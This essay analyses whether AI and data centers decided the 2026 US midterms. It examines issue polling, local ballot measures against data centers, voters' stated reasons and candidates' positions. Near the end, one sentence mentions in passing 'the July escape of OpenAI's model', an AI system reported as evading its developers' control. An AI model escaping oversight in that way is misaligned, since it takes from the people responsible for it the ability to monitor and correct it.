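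The weak point in this argument is that it relies on questions about voters' top issue. An issue can influence many votes without being anyone's main concern, and most issues that campaigns fight over would also look marginal by this standard. Abortion ranked behind AI in the July list, and few strategists would call abortion irrelevant to American elections.

### The case that it is rising from a low base

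Britschgi argues that 3 percent, though small, is a large increase, because nobody would have named data centers as their top issue in 2024. He infers the 2024 figure rather than citing a poll, but the inference is reasonable. Campaigns and voters mostly ignored the subject then, and as late as February 2026 Echelon Insights left AI off its list of 15 issues, which included drug abuse. By July, AI was on the list and tied with the environment, which has had an organized movement behind it for half a century.

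The argument is more persuasive because of his politics. Reason is a libertarian magazine, and he thinks Trump is right about the benefits of data centers, so he would not have wanted to find that voters had punished the president for supporting them.

A group of 3 percent can matter in a close race if it really votes on the issue. Suppose those voters would otherwise have split evenly, but went 80 to 20 for the candidate who opposed data centers. The margin would move by:

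3 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 1.8 points

With Cygnal's 1 percent, it would move by 0.6 points. Neither shift would have changed the result in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews won by 4.4 points, but either could decide some close House races. The calculation assumes that the candidates differ clearly on data centers, but by the fall many no longer did.

If prices ease and Wlezien is right about "most important problem" answers, the share of voters who name AI would rise even if nobody cared more about it. Nick Penniman, who runs Issue One, told the Newsweek panel that "we're just seeing the beginning of AI driving election cycles." Worry about jobs gives his view some support, since it had been growing before the election and doesn't depend on whether anyone builds a data center nearby.

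## Was the vote against data centers a vote about AI?

Voters in ten states sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026, usually by about three to one. Most were probably voting about electricity bills, land and who decides what is built. In one national poll, 15 percent of voters named harms from AI as their worry about data centers, and 23 percent named higher electricity bills.

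### What was on the ballot

The count of 41 comes from Ballotpedia, a nonprofit encyclopedia of elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Ohio had 21 of the measures, Illinois seven, Maine four and Kansas three. California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin had one each.

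The measures that passed included five complete bans and 12 partial ones. According to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, several Ohio towns, including Conneaut and Defiance, banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power. That is roughly what 20,000 homes use. Three Maine towns passed six-month moratoriums. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters gave themselves the final say on any project costing more than $450 million at one proposed data center site.

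Four of the defeated measures were in Wilmington, Ohio, where the city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers and residents petitioned to overturn its decision. In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected the village's agreement with EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant. Seven other defeated measures were nonbinding questions that asked residents to support data centers.

The pollster Alex Lundry, who tracked the results on election night, counts 47 measures that day in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), of which 46 went against data centers. Ballotpedia also has a total of 46 out of 47, but for the whole year up to November 13, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Voters decided six of those measures before November, which leaves 41 for November, six fewer than Lundry counts. He lists seven moratoriums in Maine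 where Ballotpedia lists three, which would explain four of the six extra measures in his count. Four more measures were due in December, in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota.

In Lundry's count, the side that wanted restrictions won 77 percent in the median measure and 73 percent of all the votes, about 260,000, added together. The second figure is lower because a minority of much closer contests pulls it down but barely affects the median. He also sorted the measures by what they asked:

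| What the measure concerned | Measures | Average vote for restricting data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory questions about allowing data centers | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Complete bans | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Reviews, zoning or public votes | 5 | 51% |
| A bond from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

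Lundry concludes that voters reject a data center they can picture, but that the vote is close when they are asked to approve a procedure. The pattern is suggestive, but the procedural group has only five measures, and the one defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, pulls the group's average down from 57 percent.

Procedural measures also involve more than limits on data centers. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, residents could get a say over a data center planned at an old power plant only by adopting zoning, which restricts what everyone can do with their land. They adopted it with 53 percent of 627 votes, the narrowest win of the night for the side favoring restrictions. Some people probably voted no mainly because they disliked zoning.

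### The exception in Harwood

Harwood is a town of about 940 people near Fargo. The Texas company Applied Digital was already building a multibillion-dollar data center there when residents proposed an amendment to the town's charter. It would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve a large industrial project. Voters rejected the amendment by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

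The headline of Greenwood's article overstates what the town decided. The amendment would not have affected the Applied Digital project, and it also covered other industries. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the amendment, said that its requirements would have been a financial burden on a small city and that the vote wasn't simply a referendum on data centers.

The amendment's supporters were angry about how the town had approved the project. Michael Swartz, who led the effort, said residents had learned of the data center only about three weeks before construction began in September 2025. The mayors of Harwood and Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements with the developer that July, according to Rogelberg's *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (2026). After the vote, supporters blamed a campaign against the measure for much of its defeat, according to *Residents challenge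 narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026). The defeat doesn't show that Harwood residents like data centers in general, though some may have been content with this one.

### What the margins can and can't show

A yes-or-no ballot measure shows which side people take but not how much they care. For example, a town could reject a data center by 700 votes to 300 even if only ten people chose a mayor because of it.

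Petitions give a better idea of how much people cared. Under Ohio's rules, Wilmington's opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures, or 35 percent of the number of people who had voted in the last governor's race. They filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Because 1,122 is 35 percent of about 3,200, the petition had:

1,529 ÷ 3,200 = 48 percent

as many signatures as the town had voters in that race. Signing a petition takes little effort, and some of the signatures may have been invalid, but few local causes reach half of a town's usual electorate. Voters then overturned the rezoning by about 80 percent, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

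Another useful measure would be how many people voted for governor but left the data center question blank. Nobody seems to have compiled those figures.

Places that vote on data centers aren't typical. A question usually gets on the ballot because a developer has arrived, or residents fear one will, and people have organized. Many attempts never reach a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents of a project collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents couldn't hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed a disputed ordinance rather than put it to a vote. The measures that reached the ballot drew about 260,000 votes, a fraction of 1 percent of a midterm electorate of over 100 million.

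The people who voted on these measures do seem to have taken the same side as most voters elsewhere. NBC's and CBS's exit polls both found that 76 percent of voters nationally opposed a data center in their community, almost exactly the median result in Lundry's count. Trapnell reports that 71 percent of Ohio residents favored a temporary ban on new data centers in an October poll by Bowling Green State University. So the landslides are probably a fair guide to which side most Americans take, but a poor one to how strongly people elsewhere feel.

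### Red places and blue places

In Alhambra, a Democratic city outside Los Angeles, 83 percent of voters chose to keep the city's ban on data centers. In Morgan County, a rural Republican county in Illinois, 88 percent voted for restrictions. Mills reported that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the Newsweek panel there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed these measures.

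Individual voters did differ by party. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, according to Lundry. But most towns contain plenty of people from both parties, which shrinks the gap between one town and another. In a town with 70 Republicans for every 30 Democrats, those figures imply that opposition would be:

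0.70 × 62 + 0.30 × 87 = 69.5 percent

In a town with the proportions reversed, it would be 79.5 percent. That ten-point gap is small compared with the variation among the actual results, which ran from 53 to 88 percent outside Harwood and depended partly on the question in each measure. Red and blue towns could easily differ by that much without it showing in 41 contests.

### How opposition grew

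Opposition rose quickly in 2026, from 49 percent early in the year to 61 percent by the summer in the Annenberg polls. These polls are the best evidence of a trend because they come from one pollster. A Gallup survey in the spring found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). By November, CBS News found large majorities against a local AI data center in every state with a competitive Senate race. Gallup surveyed adults and the exit polls surveyed voters, so the difference between Gallup's 70 percent and the exit polls' 76 percent may not be a real increase.

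Opposition to data centers also rises the closer they are to home. In a Stockton University poll reported by Lundry, people in New Jersey split 40 to 40 percent on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town.

If people objected to data centers mainly because of what AI might do to society, their answers should barely depend on where a data center is built, because a model trained in Texas is just as capable as one trained in New Jersey. Opposition was 25 points higher on the local question than on the national one, which suggests that much of it is about having the building nearby. That doesn't explain why 40 percent opposed data centers even nationally, and AI could be part of the reason.

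### The reasons people give

Lundry's main source on people's reasons is a late-October survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling company TrueDot.ai. When asked what worried them about data centers, 23 percent named higher electricity bills, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the power grid and 13 percent water use. Concerns about electricity and water account for about half of the answers.

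OpenAI paid for the survey and would probably prefer to hear that people worry about their bills, since a company can offer to pay more for its electricity. But the poll also has findings unfavorable to the industry, including the tie for second place between AI and the grid.

Other polls group the reasons differently. In Gallup's survey, 72 percent cited environmental or quality-of-life concerns, according to *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), a post by the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. Those concerns could include water, noise, traffic and the loss of farmland. The two results are compatible, because a person who gives several reasons can cite both the environment and electric bills.

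In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new data center nearby to raise their electric bill. About 80 percent of people who had lived in the same home for three years told Consumer Reports their bill had gone up, though data centers were only one of the causes.

Supporters of data centers usually promise jobs, and opponents don't believe them. Brent Buchanan, the Republican pollster who runs Cygnal, heard people in his focus groups describe data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works." A factory using as much land and power would employ people from the area.

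**Distrust of officials and tech companies.** In the TrueDot survey, 28 percent of voters said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who said the same of data centers. Harwood's nondisclosure agreements are an example of why people feel that way. Some of Buchanan's participants also wondered whether data centers would help companies spy on them or collect more of their personal data.

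**AI itself.** Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic campaigns in Texas, Michigan and elsewhere, said the voters he heard from felt that "the world was spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. Persily connected these frustrations to an older distrust of large technology companies, especially social media platforms, and argued that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers. People who feel this way may not tell a pollster they are worried about AI, so 15 percent could be too low. But surveys often use the phrase "AI data centers," which reminds people of AI before they answer.

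### A land-use dispute or unease about AI?

The 2026 votes against data centers may belong to a long tradition of American fights over landfills, highways and power plants. On this reading, people don't want a large, noisy building that uses a lot of power next to their homes, whatever happens inside it. The Stockton poll fits this explanation, and so does the vote in Wilmington, where the rezoning would have let another developer take over the land after the first deal collapsed.

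The other reading is that people are uneasy about AI and have found something they can vote against. Supporters can point out that data centers existed for decades without provoking this much opposition. Most opponents don't live near one, and opposition rose by 12 points in about half a year, much too fast for the rise to have come mainly from people who had just had one built nearby. Mamo's and Persily's accounts also fit this reading.

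Lundry favors a third explanation, that the vote was about the cost of living. People who can't vote on grocery prices can vote down a 200-acre campus that they think will raise their power bill. Unlike the land-use explanation, this one accounts for opposition from households that never see a data center, since their rates can rise too. It also explains why opposition spread so quickly in a year when people were already upset about prices.

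The speed of the change is weaker evidence of unease about AI than it looks. AI companies were building more and larger data centers in 2026, electricity bills were rising, and the press was covering the protests. Any of these could have increased opposition among people who had no opinion about AI.

A survey experiment would be the best way to separate the explanations. A pollster could describe the same building to everyone, with the same acreage, water use and effect on bills, but tell half of them that it would train AI models and the other half that it would store bank records and stream films. The difference in opposition between the two groups would measure the effect of AI. A second version could say that the building would train AI models but not affect bills. No pollster seems to have published such an experiment.

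Buchanan's focus groups came closest to answering this question. Some participants didn't change their minds when they heard that data centers also run services such as GPS navigation and Netflix, which suggests that AI wasn't their main objection. But Buchanan said a common reply was that those services already worked fine, so there was no need to build more. That is partly a complaint about AI, since AI is the main reason companies want so many new data centers. Focus groups are also small, and Buchanan was summarizing them from memory.

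A rough calculation shows how much AI could have mattered to the ballot measures. Suppose that 15 percent of the people who voted for restrictions did so only because of AI, as in the TrueDot survey, and would otherwise have switched sides. In the median contest, the vote for restrictions would fall to:

77 × 0.85 = 65 percent

Data centers would still have lost by almost two to one. About 35 percent of voters would have to be motivated only by AI to bring the median contest to a tie. That is more than twice the TrueDot figure, which may be too high here because many people who worry about AI also worry about their bills. Unease about AI probably widened the margins, and it may have decided a few of the closest contests.

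The vote still matters for AI policy, because a town that bans data centers to protect its water also makes it harder to build AI. But politicians who treat the result as a mandate for stricter rules on AI models seem to be misreading most voters. Mamo, who wants Democrats to win, was also wary of treating the vote as a mandate for a national ban on data center construction, because some parts of the country want the investment.

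### Did candidates gain by running against data centers?

Many of the winners had pledged to clamp down on data centers, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted in Ohio by about five points, and Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt new data center approvals, beat Governor Greg Abbott in Texas.

Almost all of these winners were Democrats, in a year when Democrats were winning nearly everywhere. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) reports that by November 6 the party had 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, its biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Bonatesta reports that Democrats had gained seats in 54 state legislative chambers and Republicans in none. Data centers can't have been at issue in all 54. Even *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo,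 2026) says that high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party had all pointed to a Democratic victory, though few people expected one so large.

Aronoff cites a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's second congressional district as a sign of how data centers affected the vote. But a landslide produces surprise wins in many districts, including those where no data centers are planned.

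Newsweek's scorecard rated every member of Congress from 1, for a skeptic of AI, to 5, for a booster. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the vote, 13, or 87 percent, were boosters. Judging whether that hurt them requires the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If that was also about 87 percent, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers, compared with 1.97 for Democrats, so a high score was partly a sign of being a Republican in a bad year for the party.

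Abbott, Mike Rogers in Michigan and Tom Tiffany in Wisconsin, all Republicans, changed sides during the campaign to support limits on data centers, and all three lost. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, made a similar change and won. In this rough check, the results followed party rather than the new position, although voters may have doubted the Republicans' sincerity.

Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports on an analysis by the group Humans First. Almost the whole country moved toward Democrats, so the swing suggests an effect of data centers only if those counties moved further than similar Republican counties without projects. If counties with projects moved 12 points and the others moved 10, for example, data centers could explain at most 2 points.

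Even that might overstate the effect, because developers look for land and power lines, often near growing cities, and such counties may have been changing politically for other reasons. Most of the projects are also in predominantly Republican states, which have 75 percent of the data centers under construction and 80 percent of those in planning, according to Cleanview research cited in CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026).

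In the analysis of ads that Reason mentioned, by contrast, Democrats who made data centers prominent in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. This is no more conclusive than the county comparison, because campaigns spent most on these ads in hard races. Almost nobody ran in favor of data centers, so there are also very few opposing candidates to compare them with.

Asking voters about their own reasons doesn't settle the matter either, because the answers depend on the wording. TrueDot split its sample at random. It asked one half how much the candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether the positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced them, 24 points fewer than when the question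 assumed some influence.

The same caution applies to NBC's exit poll, in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, especially since 90 percent said the same about government corruption and 89 percent about the cost of living. Even the 33 percent probably includes many people who would have voted the same way regardless.

Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that data center concerns probably didn't flip many votes, while Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) argues that the backlash helped the party. Both could be right. The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek, "This election was about costs and corruption." Data centers gave Democrats a concrete example for arguments they were already making on both subjects, because builders had tax breaks while voters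 had higher bills. That could have helped the party slightly without changing many votes on its own.

### Jobs, children and catastrophe

Unease about AI was probably not the main reason for the vote, because it should also have produced more votes and ads about other AI issues than it did. More than a quarter of workers feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete, and in September about half of Democrats and three in ten Republicans called AI's risks very serious. But most of the technology ads that the Tech Oversight Project found tied data centers and Big Tech to the cost of living or to corruption. Fewer were about AI's dangers, children's safety or insurers' use of AI to deny health coverage.

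The group argues that campaigns poll and test their messages before paying to air them, so the choices of over 130 campaigns are strong evidence of what works. The same reasoning suggests that campaigns found less to gain from other worries about AI, or didn't think them worth testing.

**Job loss** should have been the strongest rival to data centers as an issue, because it affects people's incomes. Mamo found younger union members in Michigan worried that AI would close off the careers they were training for, and Persily heard the same from programmers at Stanford. But people usually feared losing a job in the future, while the power bill had already arrived. It is also hard to prove that AI caused a layoff.

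Politicians had little to offer these workers. Mamo mentioned training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but said, "I don't think we have a robust policy response." A county can refuse a building permit, but it can't stop an employer in another state from automating an office. Worry about AI and jobs may also have affected votes without showing up in polls as concern about AI, since a voter who fears for their job can tell a pollster that the economy is the top issue.

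Some ads promised to protect children from technology. The subject is emotional, but it is what political scientists call a valence issue, one on which nearly all voters want the same outcome. Such an issue moves votes only if people think one candidate would do a better job. No candidate wants chatbots to harm children, so an opponent has nothing to attack unless the candidate's record includes a bad vote or a suspicious donation.

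Officials had made decisions about data centers that voters could hold against them. Brown could say that Husted had given away $2.5 billion in tax breaks, and Wilmington's residents could overturn their own council's decision. Few officials had made a comparable decision about chatbots.

The July escape of OpenAI's model and the September warnings from company leaders brought catastrophic risk from AI more attention than it had ever had in a campaign. It still had no natural place on a local ballot, because the remedies that Persily and Nick Penniman discussed on the Newsweek panel, such as testing AI systems before release and a dedicated federal agency, are matters for Congress. The warnings also came after campaigns had chosen most of their themes, and Trump gave Republican voters a reason to discount them by calling them a hoax.

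Abdul El-Sayed, who wanted to ban superintelligence, won his Senate race in Michigan. But he had also linked AI to jobs and affordability and held a rally at a data center site, so we can't tell from his victory how many voters were thinking about an AI catastrophe. Voters who took that danger seriously might also not have based their House vote on it, if they thought one member among 435 was unlikely to change what AI companies did.
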